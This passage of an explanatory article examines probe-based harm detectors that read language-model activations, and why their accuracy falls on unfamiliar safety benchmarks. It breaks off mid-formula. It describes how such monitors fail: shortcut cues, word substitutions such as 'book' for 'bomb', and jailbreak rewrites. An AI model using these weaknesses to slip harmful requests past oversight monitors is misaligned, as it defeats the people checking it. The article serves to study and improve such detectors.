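# Harm detectors built on language-model activations, and how they hold up when the safety benchmark changes

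## How activation-based harm detectors work and how safety benchmarks differ

An activation-based harm detector is a small classifier that estimates whether a message to a large language model is harmful. Its input is the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing the message, rather than the text itself. The model has to compute these numbers anyway, so the detector adds little computation, and it can flag a message before the model starts its answer. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), the technique began as a diagnostic tool that Alain and Bengio used in 2016 to find where different information is located inside a trained network, and later researchers turned it into a safety monitor.

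Developers train and test these detectors on safety benchmarks, which are collections of prompts labelled harmful or harmless. The detectors often score close to perfect when the test prompts come from the same collections as the training prompts, but often score much lower on prompts that someone else collected, worded or labelled. Either the detector or the benchmarks can cause this gap.

### Activations and read positions

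A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token gets a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers, and this vector passes through a stack of layers (32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that several of the studies use). Every layer adds something to the vector. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, write one step as

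$$h_t^{l} = h_t^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{l}(x_t) + \mathrm{MLP}^{l}(x_t)$$

Here $h_t^l$ is the vector for token $t$ after layer $l$, called the activation or hidden state. The attention term, $\mathrm{Attn}$, brings in information from the token itself and the tokens before it. The $\mathrm{MLP}$ term is the output of a small network that transforms each token's vector separately.

The activation on each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. In "how to kill the lights in my room?", a harmless question that Zhao and colleagues use, the activation on "kill" cannot reflect the later word "lights", but the activation on "room" can. Detectors therefore tend to read activations near the end of the prompt. A chat model receives the user's message inside a chat template, a fixed set of markers that show where the message stops and where the answer should start. A detector can read,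 for example, the last token of the user's own words or the last token of the template, just before the answer. Activations at both positions can reflect the whole request, yet Zhao and colleagues concluded that they carry different information, so two detectors that differ only in read position may not be measuring the same thing. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, reads the last token of the user's message.

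The alternative is pooling, which combines the activations of many tokens. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains that a single activation holds context from earlier tokens only in compressed and filtered form, and that pooling can recover signal that no one position keeps. Mean pooling averages over tokens. For a linear score, averaging the activations first gives the same result as scoring each token and averaging the scores, because $\theta^\top\big(\tfrac{1}{N}\sum_t h_t\big) = \tfrac{1}{N}\sum_t \theta^\top h_t$.

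Max pooling has no such equivalence, and the term refers to two different procedures. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) defines it as taking the highest token score in the sequence. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, takes the maximum of each coordinate separately and scores the resulting vector, which may not match any actual token. In attention pooling, the probe also learns how much weight to give each token.

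The choice between the highest token score and the mean matters most for long prompts. If five tokens out of 200 score 1 and the rest score 0, the highest score is 1 and the mean is 0.025. Template markers dilute the mean further. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, found that these markers made up 53% of the tokens in a training example for one of their detectors, and excluded them.

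### Training a probe

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations while the model stays unchanged. The developer runs labelled prompts through the model, saves each prompt's activation at one layer and one read position, and fits a rule that turns an activation into a harm score. Llorente-Saguer does this with 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, and uses another 50 of each to choose the layer. This rule is called the readout, and three basic kinds recur. In *Geometry-Lite*, Sim and Park (2026) compute all three, with positive scores for safe prompts. The formulas below reverse the sign so that a high score means harmful.

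A class-mean readout uses only two vectors, the average activation of the harmful training prompts, $\mu_H$, and that of the harmless ones, $\mu_S$. It can compare distances,

$$s(h) = \lVert h-\mu_S\rVert_2 - \lVert h-\mu_H\rVert_2$$

or project the activation on the line between the means,

$$s(h) = \frac{(\mu_H-\mu_S)^\top h}{\lVert \mu_H-\mu_S\rVert}$$

The two versions rank prompts identically if one squares the distances before subtracting, because the term $\lVert h\rVert^2$ cancels and leaves $2(\mu_H-\mu_S)^\top h$ plus a constant. Without squaring, the boundary halfway between the means stays the same, but the ranking away from it can change. Zhao and colleagues instead score a prompt by its activation's cosine similarity to the harmful centre minus its similarity to the harmless one.

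A nearest-neighbour readout drops the averages and looks at individual training prompts. For a new activation it finds the $k$ closest harmful and the $k$ closest harmless ones (Sim and Park use $k=8$ and cosine distance) and subtracts the mean distances:

$$s(h) = \bar d_S(h) - \bar d_H(h)$$

This method can follow a curved or patchy border between the classes, unlike a method that uses only the class means, but it depends on having similar prompts in the training set.

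Logistic regression fits a boundary. It rescales each coordinate to mean zero and unit spread, giving $z$, and computes

$$p(\text{harmful}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^\top z + b)}}$$

An optimiser then adjusts the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ until the probabilities match the training labels as well as possible, with a penalty on large weights.

Each readout has a geometric bias, an assumption about how harmful and harmless activations lie in space, and this assumption matters when the benchmark changes. Suppose, as a made-up example, that two independent features differ between the classes in training. The first tracks harm, and its class averages are 2 apart, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The second reflects only where the prompts came from, and its averages are 1 apart, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The class-mean direction weights the features by these gaps, so harm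 gets twice the weight of prompt source. The best linear boundary for bell-shaped data weights each feature by its gap divided by the squared standard deviation, which gives 2 for harm and 100 for prompt source. Logistic regression moves towards that boundary given enough data and a light penalty. On a new benchmark without the prompt-source difference, the fitted boundary loses most of the signal it relied on.

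The opposite can also happen. If the accidental feature has a gap of 5 and a spread of 10, it outweighs harm in the class means (5 against 2) but gets almost no weight in the fitted boundary (0.05 against 2). Which readout is safer therefore depends on the gaps and spreads of accidental features in real benchmarks.

### Measuring a detector

Most of the studies use AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it needs no threshold. It requires both harmful and harmless prompts, so it can't be computed from a collection of harmful prompts alone. Accuracy at a fixed threshold is the share of all prompts classified correctly. The true-positive rate (TPR) at a fixed false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmful prompts flagged when the threshold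 is set to flag a stated share of harmless prompts, often 1% or 5%.

These can part company. Imagine a detector whose training benchmark gave every harmless prompt a score below 0.4 and every harmful one a score above 0.6, so that its builder set the threshold at 0.5. On a new benchmark of ten prompts it gives these scores:

| Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.83 |
| 0.95 | 0.74 |
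| 0.91 | 0.70 |
| 0.88 | 0.66 |
| 0.79 | 0.61 |

The harmful prompt scores higher than the harmless one in 24 of the 25 possible pairs (in the exception, the harmful prompt scores 0.79 and the harmless one 0.83), so the AUROC is 0.96. Yet all ten scores are above the old threshold of 0.5, so the detector flags every prompt and its accuracy is 50%, no better than chance. A threshold of 0.85 would raise accuracy to 90%, but the builder needs labelled prompts from the new benchmark to find it. Bajwa and Poesio prefer AUROC partly because no threshold is comparable between familiar and new data, but anyone running the detector still needs a threshold.

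Reporting TPR at a fixed FPR only partly solves the problem. Llorente-Saguer computes it from the scores on the evaluation prompts themselves, which amounts to choosing a new threshold for each test. The result therefore shows whether harmful prompts get the highest scores, but not whether a previously chosen threshold still works. In the invented example, TPR is 80% with no false alarms and 100% at an FPR of 20%. No FPR between 0% and 20% is possible, because with five harmless prompts each false alarm adds 20 percentage points. Measuring TPR at 1% FPR requires at least a hundred harmless prompts, and with exactly a hundred, a single unusual one can determine the result.

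### How the benchmarks came about

Most safety benchmarks are designed to test language models, not to train detectors. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*. They classed 170 as tests of risks that the designers had defined beforehand, and found that 166 rely mainly or entirely on the proportion of passes and failures. A test of whether a model refuses harmful requests doesn't need harmless prompts, but a detector does, so its builders often take the harmless half of their data from somewhere else.

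The collections also differ considerably in form. The invented, harmless examples in this table show only the kind of text each collection holds.

| Kind of text | Collections | Harmless example of the form |
|---|---|---|
| Written commands | AdvBench, HarmBench, JailbreakBench | "Write a tutorial on how to fold a paper crane" |
| Questions | DoNotAnswer | "Which documents do I need to adopt a dog?" |
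| Matched safe and unsafe prompts | XSTest | "How do I kill a process on my laptop?", beside a harmful question of similar build |
| Adversarial rewrites | WildJailbreak | "Imagine two bots. One explains to the other, step by step, how to fold a paper crane" |
| Real user messages | ToxicChat | "can u make this email to my landlord sound nicer" |
| Preference data | BeaverTails, PKU-SafeRLHF | "How do I get my cat into its carrier?", with two answers and a mark on the preferred one |
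| Ordinary instructions | Alpaca | "Suggest three names for a bakery" |

The command collections are small. Llorente-Saguer counts 520 direct instructions in AdvBench and 100 harmful goals in JailbreakBench. HarmBench has 510 "behaviours", meaning harmful things a model might do, of which researchers often use the 200 standard ones. DoNotAnswer has 939 prompts, all harmful, according to *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation* (Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues, 2026). XSTest's 250 safe prompts resemble harmful ones on the surface and are used to catch models that refuse too much. WildJailbreak contains jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request with role play or some other framing to get past a model's training. Alpaca, a general dataset for training models to follow instructions, is the usual source of harmless prompts.

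Preference data raises a separate problem because annotators judged answers. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) point out in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* that the "chosen" answer in PKU-SafeRLHF is only the safer of two. They used GPT-4o-mini to classify the answers, and it rated 82.2% of the chosen ones unsafe. In HH-RLHF, a similar collection from Anthropic, the rejected answer is often just the less helpful one, and the same classifier rated 87.2% of rejected answers safe. Only 10,931 of the 92,840 pairs in the two collections had a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one.

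Labels for question-and-answer pairs have to be converted before they can be used to test a detector that reads only prompts. If the answer to a harmless question about a cat recommends a dangerous sedative, the pair is harmful but the question is not. If someone asks for a weapon and the model politely refuses, the request is harmful but the pair is not. A detector that judges either prompt correctly will be marked wrong if it is scored against the pair's label, and the error will look like a failure to generalise.

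### Four things that change between benchmarks

A move from one benchmark to another can change the source of the prompts, their wording, their mix of topics and their labelling.

Benchmarks differ in source, which covers any feature of the prompts that comes from who wrote them or how they were stored. Llorente-Saguer noticed that the harmful prompts in AdvBench all end with a full stop, while Alpaca's instructions typically do not, so a classifier could separate the two almost perfectly by punctuation alone. He removed the final punctuation from every prompt, which removes this difference but not any others he didn't notice.

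A change of wording alters how a request is phrased but not its intent. Zhao and colleagues use three kinds: adding a string of optimised tokens to the end of the request, rewriting it with persuasion techniques, and inserting it into a ready-made jailbreak template.

Topic mix is the share of prompts that involve each kind of harm. In the cleaned collection that Kumar and colleagues use for training, malware and cyberattacks account for 2.1% of prompts. In their test set, which combines the benchmarks AdvBench, SorryBench and HEx-PHI, the share is 11.8%. The share for privacy violations falls from 10.0% to 3.4%. A detector's overall score can change even if it handles each topic as well as before, because hard topics have become more common.

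Finally, two benchmarks can contain the same text but label it differently. Kumar and colleagues compared four automatic judges with human labels on 200 model answers. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the humans on 93.0% of them and Claude Sonnet 5 on 82.0%. Because there were only two possible labels, these two judges must have disagreed with each other on at least 11% of the answers, so using one instead of the other to label a benchmark built from these answers would change at least that share of its labels.

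Natural benchmarks mix all four changes, so a drop in performance between two of them is hard to interpret. Deliberately rewriting prompts narrows the possible causes but does not isolate one change perfectly. Gugg and colleagues, for instance, had GPT-4o move harmful prompts into the settings of finance, social media, sports and chemical engineering while keeping the intent, and had a second model rate the results. Average quality ranged from 3.54 to 4.54 out of 5. The rewriting was meant to change the topic, but because GPT-4o wrote every new version, the wording and source changed too, and some of the intent may have been lost in the lower-rated versions.

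### Datasets with only one class

Differences in source cause the most trouble when every prompt in a dataset has the same label, because the source then determines the label. Fomin assembled 18 datasets of malicious and benign prompts and merged two that were nearly the same. Of the resulting 17, six were entirely malicious, five were entirely benign and six had both. If every prompt from WildJailbreak is malicious and every message from Enron, a collection of company emails, is benign, then email headers become a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to harm.

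If a detector is trained on AdvBench commands with full stops and Alpaca instructions without them, it can make almost no mistakes by using the rule "harmful if it ends in a full stop". Testing it on more prompts from these two collections will not expose the rule, because they are punctuated the same way. But the rule would label every harmful question in DoNotAnswer as harmless, because those prompts end in question marks.

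The class-mean readout has no protection against this, because the vector $\mu_H-\mu_S$ contains every average difference between the two groups, whether it comes from harm, the imperative style of a command or punctuation. Matched prompts help because, as Bajwa and Poesio note, subtracting one member of a pair from the other cancels whatever the two share. XSTest is close to this design, but a dataset that merely contains both classes is further from it because its safe and unsafe prompts may still come from different sources.

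### Testing whether two sets of prompts differ

One can measure the shift between two sets of prompts without a harm detector, by training a classifier to tell the sets apart. Statisticians call this a classifier two-sample test. The label now marks which set a prompt came from, 0 for the first and 1 for the second. If the classifier does better than chance on held-out prompts, the sets differ in some way it can use. Otherwise, the test has found no difference.

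Kumar and colleagues used the test to compare their training prompts with each of their three test benchmarks. They used a sentence encoder to turn each prompt into a vector, a list of numbers reflecting its meaning, and fitted a logistic regression to tell the two sets apart, with equal numbers of prompts from each. They trained on four fifths of the prompts, tested on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every fifth had been used for testing. As a baseline, they also split the training prompts into two halves and tried to tell those apart.

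| Training prompts against | AUROC, main encoder | AUROC, second encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Other half of the training prompts | 0.503 | 0.512 |
| AdvBench | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| SorryBench | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| HEx-PHI | 0.964 | 0.962 |

The reference row makes the other rows convincing because the method finds no signal there, where none exists. On AdvBench, it ranks about 998 of every 1,000 pairs correctly. Two different encoders give consistent results, so the finding does not depend on just one of them.

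Topic mix surely explains part of the separation, since kinds of harm that each make up less than 5% of the training prompts account for 14.0% of that set in total but 38.6% of the test prompts. The share of prompts that are not clearly harmful also differs, at 10.6% in training and 4.4% in the tests. Style may contribute too. The AUROC does not show how much each difference contributes, and values this close to the maximum are little help in judging which benchmark differs most from the training set.

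The test alone cannot predict how much a harm detector's performance will drop. Suppose a linear detector has direction $w$, and the new benchmark adds the same vector $\delta$ to the activation of every prompt. Every score then changes by $w^\top\delta$. If $\delta$ is perpendicular to $w$, this change is zero and the detector is unaffected, even though a two-sample classifier could tell the sets apart perfectly. Otherwise, all scores move by the same amount, as in the table of ten, so the ranking stays the same but the threshold fails. AUROC drops only when the change affects harmful and harmless prompts differently or makes their scores overlap more. Fomin therefore also trains a classifier on the activations to identify each prompt's dataset, then checks how much the directions that reveal the dataset overlap with those that separate malicious from benign prompts.

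## Training on one source and testing on another

The most direct way to test how a benchmark shift affects a detector is to train it on one harmful and one harmless collection, then test it on collections from elsewhere. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) did this with seven language models in *False Sense of Security*, then ran follow-up experiments to find out what their probes had learned. The study appeared in July 2026 in the Findings of ACL, a computational linguistics venue. They concluded that such probes learn superficial patterns of wording rather than harmfulness. Their experiments provide good evidence of this for the probes they trained, but much less evidence about whether a better probe could find harm in the same activations.

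### The drop outside the training source

Each probe is a support vector machine that reads the last token's activation at the last layer. Like logistic regression, a support vector machine fits a boundary to labelled examples, but it places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, and the harmful ones came from either BeaverTailsEval (the evaluation part of the BeaverTails collection) or ForbiddenQuestions. Wang and colleagues drew at most 500 prompts from any one collection. They trained one probe for each combination of seven models and two harmful training sets, for a total of 14.

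The probes correctly classified about 99% of new prompts from the training collections, but their accuracy on AdvBench and HarmBench ranged from 0.0% to 43.4%. The most accurate probe, trained on BeaverTailsEval using activations from Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, still missed more than half of the harmful prompts in AdvBench.

### Why recall can fall below one half

AdvBench and HarmBench contain only harmful prompts, so accuracy on them is the same as recall, or the true-positive rate. This makes 50% a less natural reference point than it seems, because a detector that flags every prompt has a recall of 100% and one that flags none has a recall of 0%, though neither can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. Interpreting a low recall also requires knowing how often the detector flags harmless prompts from an unfamiliar source.

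In tests by Wang and colleagues, nine of the 14 probes flagged a larger share of Dolly, a collection of harmless instructions written by employees of the software company Databricks, than of HarmBench. A misplaced threshold alone can't explain this. If all scores had fallen but the ranking had stayed intact, those probes would have flagged the harmful prompts at least as often as the harmless ones at any threshold. Wang and colleagues report no AUROC, which would measure the ranking directly.

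A small model shows how it could come about. Suppose each prompt has a harm feature $m$, which is $+1$ for harmful and $-1$ for harmless, and a form feature $f$, which is $+1$ if the prompt is written like the harmful training data and $-1$ if it is written like the harmless training data. The probe computes

$$s = a\,m + b\,f$$

and flags the prompt if $s>0$. In training, form and label coincide, so $f=m$ and the score is $(a+b)\,m$. Any positive $a$ and $b$ classify the training data perfectly, and nothing in the labels favours a large $a$ over a large $b$. Now take a harmful prompt written in the harmless form. Its score is $a-b$. A harmless prompt in the harmful form scores $b-a$. With $a=1$ and $b=2$, the training prompts score $3$ and $-3$, the harmful test prompt scores $-1$ and the harmless one scores $+1$. The probe gets both wrong, and no threshold helps because the two are in the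 wrong order.

The harm feature has the same strength in this example before and after the change. The probe simply gives it too little weight.

*The Illusion of Intent*, which reports on probes for malicious intent in several language models, appears to show the same reversal. Removing the words that best predicted the label lowered AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10, far below chance. The probe still separated the two classes, but it almost always scored harmful prompts lower than harmless ones, so reversing the sign of the score would produce an excellent detector for those particular prompts.

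### Did the probes learn to tell questions from commands?

In Wang and colleagues' first experiment, the form feature could be whether a prompt is a question or a command, since the harmful training prompts may be mostly questions and the harmless ones mostly commands.

The descriptions of the datasets are consistent with a probe having learned the rule "questions are harmful". *BeaverTails* (2023) introduces a collection of question-and-answer pairs sorted into 14 categories of harm, and *Representation Noising* (2024) describes it as a dataset for harmful question answering. Its evaluation part has 700 unsafe prompts across the 14 categories, according to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026). ForbiddenQuestions, judging by its name, is a set of questions. Alpaca consists of instructions, some with a piece of text to work on, and answers generated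 by an older OpenAI model, as *Towards Inference-time Category-wise Safety Steering for Large Language Models* (2024) explains.

| Collection | Use | Usual form | Result of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval, ForbiddenQuestions | Harmful, training | Questions | Flagged, correctly |
| Alpaca | Harmless, training | Commands | Passed, correctly |
| AdvBench, HarmBench | Harmful, test | Commands | Passed, wrongly |
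| Dolly | Harmless, test | Many questions | Often flagged, wrongly |

This matches both the low recall and the false alarms on Dolly, but it is an inference from the make-up of the datasets. Wang and colleagues make the broader claim that the probes learned "instructional patterns" and trigger words. The rule also can't fully explain the results, because a probe that used nothing else would miss nearly every AdvBench command, and the Qwen probe caught 43.4% of them. Alpaca and BeaverTailsEval also differ in length, tone and topic, and any of these could have contributed. A direct test would replace Alpaca with harmless questions, for example from the NaturalQuestions collection of search queries, and see whether recall on AdvBench recovers.

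Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) came closest to that test in *Mood Matters*. They started from JailbreakBench, which pairs 100 harmful prompts with 100 harmless ones on related subjects, all written as commands. They had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct rewrite each prompt in seven other grammatical forms, including four kinds of question, and checked samples of each form by hand. They then built a class-mean readout from 70% of the commands. It averages the activations of all tokens, applies the cosine-similarity score of Zhao and colleagues, and averages the scores over the layers. On the remaining 30% of prompts, the readout was about 70% accurate, both on the original commands and on each of the seven other forms.

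Because the harmful and harmless prompts in this training set have the same form, putting weight on $b$ wouldn't help the probe separate them. That would explain why accuracy didn't drop. But 70% is a modest score, partly because the harmless prompts deliberately resemble the harmful ones. Each test set also has only about 60 prompts, too few to rule out a drop of several points. And Klerings and colleagues changed the readout and the pooling as well as the data, so their result doesn't show which change kept accuracy stable. It makes the question-against-command explanation more plausible but doesn't confirm it for Wang and colleagues' probes.

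An earlier experiment found a similar effect when training the language models themselves. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) compared models that learned safe behaviour from harmful questions with models that learned it from the same requests phrased as instructions. The models trained on questions gave less safe answers to malicious instructions than those trained on instructions or on a mixture of the two. The experiment tested the models' written answers and used no probe, but the difference came from changing only the form of the training requests.

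### Word counts score as well as activations

Wang and colleagues next asked whether the benchmarks need activations at all. They trained naive Bayes classifiers on n-grams, which are runs of one or more consecutive words. Such a classifier counts how often each n-gram $g$ occurs in the harmful and harmless training prompts, and scores a new prompt $x$ by adding up the evidence:

$$\log\frac{P(H\mid x)}{P(S\mid x)}=\log\frac{P(H)}{P(S)}+\sum_g n_g(x)\,\log\frac{P(g\mid H)}{P(g\mid S)}$$

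Here $H$ and $S$ stand for harmful and harmless, and $n_g(x)$ is the number of times $g$ occurs in the prompt. If "how do" is common among the harmful prompts and rare in Alpaca, each occurrence pushes the score towards harmful, regardless of what follows. The method performed about as well as the probes, although it uses no information about meaning or about word order beyond the length of the n-gram.

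Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, also report that on many public benchmarks the label can be predicted from the words alone. They trained probes on Qwen2.5-7B with increasing numbers of prompts, and on several public benchmarks the AUROC was already close to its ceiling with 32 prompts.

A word counter with no access to meaning can also score 99%, which is a strong reason to distrust that score as evidence that a probe detects harm. The two classifiers may still use different cues. One might rely on the phrase "how do" and the other on the danger of the request, and they would score the same on the training source. Finding out whether they use the same cues requires changing those cues and measuring the effect on each classifier, for instance by comparing probes with text-only classifiers on reworded prompts.

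### Keeping the form and removing the harm

The most informative follow-up test of the probes alters the cues directly. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the dangerous terms in harmful prompts with harmless words that look or sound similar, such as "book" for "bomb", while keeping the number of words, the grammar and the sentence structure. These "cleaned" prompts have the form of harmful benchmark prompts, but their requests are no longer harmful. The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of them as harmful.

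GPT-4o then paraphrased the cleaned prompts, keeping their harmless meaning but changing the instructional phrases and sentence structures. Accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The next table converts the AdvBench accuracies into the share of prompts flagged, so that the three conditions can be compared.

| Model | Harmful originals | Cleaned, original form | Cleaned, then paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
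| Gemma-3-4b-it | 99.0% | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 99.5% | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 99.5% | 73.6% | 0.2% |

Changing the form while the content stays harmless cuts the share flagged by 58 to 75 percentage points. Replacing the harmful words while the form stays the same has a smaller effect of 20 to 26 points, so these probes didn't rely on form alone. That smaller effect may come from harm itself or from alarming words, and the experiment can't separate the two because GPT-4o removed both at once.

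The probes in this experiment recognised 99% of the original AdvBench prompts, far more than any probe in the first experiment, so their harmful training prompts can't have come only from BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. A probe can't separate the commands in AdvBench and HarmBench from ordinary commands, such as Alpaca's, by telling questions from commands. It must use some other feature of the source, perhaps AdvBench's stock openings, which often ask for a tutorial or a guide, or the final full stops that Llorente-Saguer noticed. If the difference between questions and commands explains the first experiment, then the second shows a different shortcut, and probes will use whichever shortcut is available in their training data.

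Wang and colleagues paraphrased the cleaned prompts but not the harmful originals, so the high accuracy on paraphrases could simply mean that the probes label anything that doesn't read like the harmful benchmark as harmless. If the probes had also labeled paraphrased harmful prompts harmless, that would have been strong evidence that they relied almost entirely on form. Continuing to flag those prompts would have shown that they were also somewhat sensitive to content.

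The cleaned prompts also depend on GPT-4o's substitutions. One example in its instructions turns "launder money" into "lauder clothes", which is safe but hardly normal English, and the odd wording might affect a probe's score. Each cleaned prompt is paired with one harmful original, so an AUROC over the originals and their cleaned versions would show whether the probe ranks harmful prompts higher when the form is nearly constant. A probe can rank them well and still put 75% of the cleaned prompts over its threshold, as in the earlier example of ten prompts that all scored above 0.5.

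To test whether the probes respond to trigger words, Wang and colleagues ran them on the safe prompts in XSTest. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of these prompts, or roughly 100 to 200. These error rates are serious for a detector that might be used with real users, but they are weaker evidence about trigger words. Many XSTest prompts are questions, and a probe trained on harmful questions could flag them for that reason alone. Testing the probes on harmless questions without alarming words would show how much of the false-alarm rate is due to the words.

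### Layers, classifiers and instruction tuning

Wang and colleagues tried three changes that might have helped the detector work on a new source. They first varied the layer, training on Alpaca and BeaverTailsEval and comparing the first, middle and last layers. Each table cell gives accuracy within the training source, followed by recall on AdvBench.

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
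|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b-it | 94.2% / 24.0% | 99.7% / 38.4% | 99.6% / 34.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 97.9% / 23.3% | 99.6% / 31.7% | 99.5% / 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 97.1% / 32.5% | 99.9% / 46.0% | 99.6% / 43.4% |

No layer comes close to solving the problem, though the middle layer does slightly better than the last in two of the three models. The first column shows that a probe at the first layer can already separate the training collections with 94% to 98% accuracy. The model has done very little processing by that layer, so the activation can't reflect much beyond individual words and punctuation. Shallow features must therefore be nearly enough to separate the collections, which agrees with the naive Bayes result.

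Wang and colleagues also replaced the support vector machine with logistic regression and with a small neural network of 100 hidden units, using activations from Gemma-3-4b-it. All three classifiers scored 99.0% on the original prompts and between about 23% and 30% on the cleaned ones. The neural network did better on the paraphrases (90.2% against 82.7% for the support vector machine). Wang and colleagues conclude from the consistency across classifiers that superficial learning is "inherent to the probing paradigm". That conclusion is too strong, because all three classifiers learned from the same prompts, in which form and label coincide, and all three adjust a boundary to fit those labels. The comparison includes no class-mean or nearest-neighbour readout, so it can't show whether a different geometric bias would have helped. It also includes no training set with matched forms.

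Finally, Wang and colleagues compared base models, trained only to predict text, with versions trained further to be helpful and safe. They write that the tuned models generalise marginally better, but their figures support this only for Gemma, where recall on AdvBench rises from 33.1% to 34.2%. Recall falls from 46.7% to 41.7% for Llama and from 45.7% to 43.4% for Qwen. Safety training evidently doesn't fix the probe's poor generalisation, and it may make no consistent difference. Wang and colleagues call for redesigned models and evaluation protocols, but they tested no remedy.

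### What the probe learned and what the activations contain

A probe's failure on a new benchmark shows that one way of weighting the activation doesn't transfer. Concluding that the activation contains no usable information about harm would require showing that every weighting fails, including those a developer would find with better data.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether Gemma, Llama and Qwen could recognise harm when asked directly. They prompted the models to answer "Yes" if a message was harmful and "No" if it was safe. The models were right on 96.5% to 99.5% of HarmBench, more than 99% of AdvBench, and nearly all of Alpaca and Dolly. Wang and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the probes, not in the models' comprehension.

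One can make this point more exact. A language model chooses its next token by multiplying the last layer's activation at the last token, after a rescaling, by one vector for each possible token. With $\tilde h$ for the rescaled activation, the preference for "Yes" over "No" is

$$z_{\text{Yes}}-z_{\text{No}}=(u_{\text{Yes}}-u_{\text{No}})^\top\tilde h$$

This readout is linear and uses the same layer and read position as the failing probes. So after a classification instruction, a linear rule can separate HarmBench from Dolly almost perfectly. It remains unclear whether the information is already there when the model merely reads the message or whether the model computes it because of the instruction. The test also left out the cleaned prompts and XSTest, so it doesn't show that the models themselves would have correctly classified the harmless prompts on which the probes did worst.

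David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, added a short instruction after the user's message, trained a probe on the instruction's last token, and tested it on benchmarks that were absent from training. On Llama-3.1-8B, asking the model to classify the input as malicious or benign raised AUROC by an average of 3.8 percentage points over nine benchmarks, while an off-topic sentence of similar length made no real difference. On HarmBench, AUROC rose from about 0.81 without an instruction to 0.91 with one. Even without an instruction, then, a probe trained on several other sources ranked a HarmBench prompt above a harmless one about 81% of the time. This figure isn't comparable with Wang and colleagues' recall, and some of it could come from the probe telling sources apart, because the shared pool of harmless prompts may differ from HarmBench in source as well as harm.

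An instruction to sort the input into classes called "A" and "B" worked about as well on Llama as one that named malice. David and Fomin argue that this rules out trigger words as the cause of the gain, because the instruction contains none. But the user's message still contains trigger words, and the probe may respond to those. David and Fomin do not claim that their probe detects harmfulness itself, and they cite Wang and colleagues to explain this caution. They also warn that accuracy at a fixed threshold understates the improvement, which on Gemma was 1.8 to 2.8 points by accuracy and 2.7 to 3.2 by AUROC.

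Wang and colleagues also plotted the activations using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Harmful prompts and their cleaned versions fall in the same region of the plot, while prompts from other sources form separate clusters. They infer that a prompt's structure shapes the activations more than its meaning does. This may well be true of the largest differences, but the plot shows only the few directions with the most variation. Two groups that overlap completely in the plot can still be easy to separate along a direction with little variation.

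Better evidence comes from training data in which the form of a request doesn't reveal its label. Wu and Wei built such data from 31 public collections of harmful requests. Claude, Anthropic's language model, rewrote each request in the words of an ordinary user and added a harmless twin that kept as many of the words as possible. For example, one request asks which printer can produce passable twenty pound notes, and its twin asks the same about stage money. If a word kept appearing only in the harmful requests or only in the harmless ones, later pairs used it in the other kind. Probe error on these pairs, measured as 1 minus AUROC, fell steadily as the models grew. The contrast between questions and commands can't explain that improvement, because both requests in a pair have the same form. However, the test pairs came from the same process as the training pairs, so the result shows that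 the activations hold information about the difference between the twins, but not that the probe would still work on someone else's benchmark.

*The Illusion of Intent* also uses training on pairs as a remedy and reports that this made its probes considerably more robust on prompts with shared vocabulary, though only in a preliminary pilot. In other experiments, directions learned from a single source, AdvBench, carried over to new benchmarks. Wang and colleagues' figures of 0.0% to 43.4% are therefore best read as measurements of particular combinations of training data and fitted boundary.

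## Holding out one dataset at a time from a pool of eighteen

Each probe in Wang and colleagues' study learned from one harmful and one harmless collection, so it could have learned any feature that separated the two instead of harm itself. Fomin, who works at the AI security company Zenity, trained on many collections at once and tested each probe on a collection it had not been trained on. AUROC fell from almost 1 to between 0.83 and 0.92, depending on the language model. Fomin looked for the cause and tried seven remedies, but none recovered much of the loss. Direct harmful requests make up less than 1% of the study's prompts, so it provides less evidence about harm detectors than its large size suggests.

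### The procedure

The pool holds about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets, and 47% of the prompts are malicious. That label covers harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret, and prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in an email, a web page or some other text that the model has to process. After the merger of two near-identical datasets, 17 remain. Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation (LODO) then works like this:

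1. Run every prompt through the language model and save one activation for each. On Llama-3.1-8B, Fomin uses the last layer and the last token of the user's message.
2. Set aside one whole dataset, for example HarmBench.
3. Fit a logistic regression on the other 16.
4. Score the HarmBench prompts with it.
5. Put HarmBench back, set aside the next dataset, and continue until all 17 have scores.

If $\mathcal{D}$ is the pool and $f_{\mathcal{D}\setminus D_i}$ is the classifier trained without dataset $D_i$, the result for that dataset is

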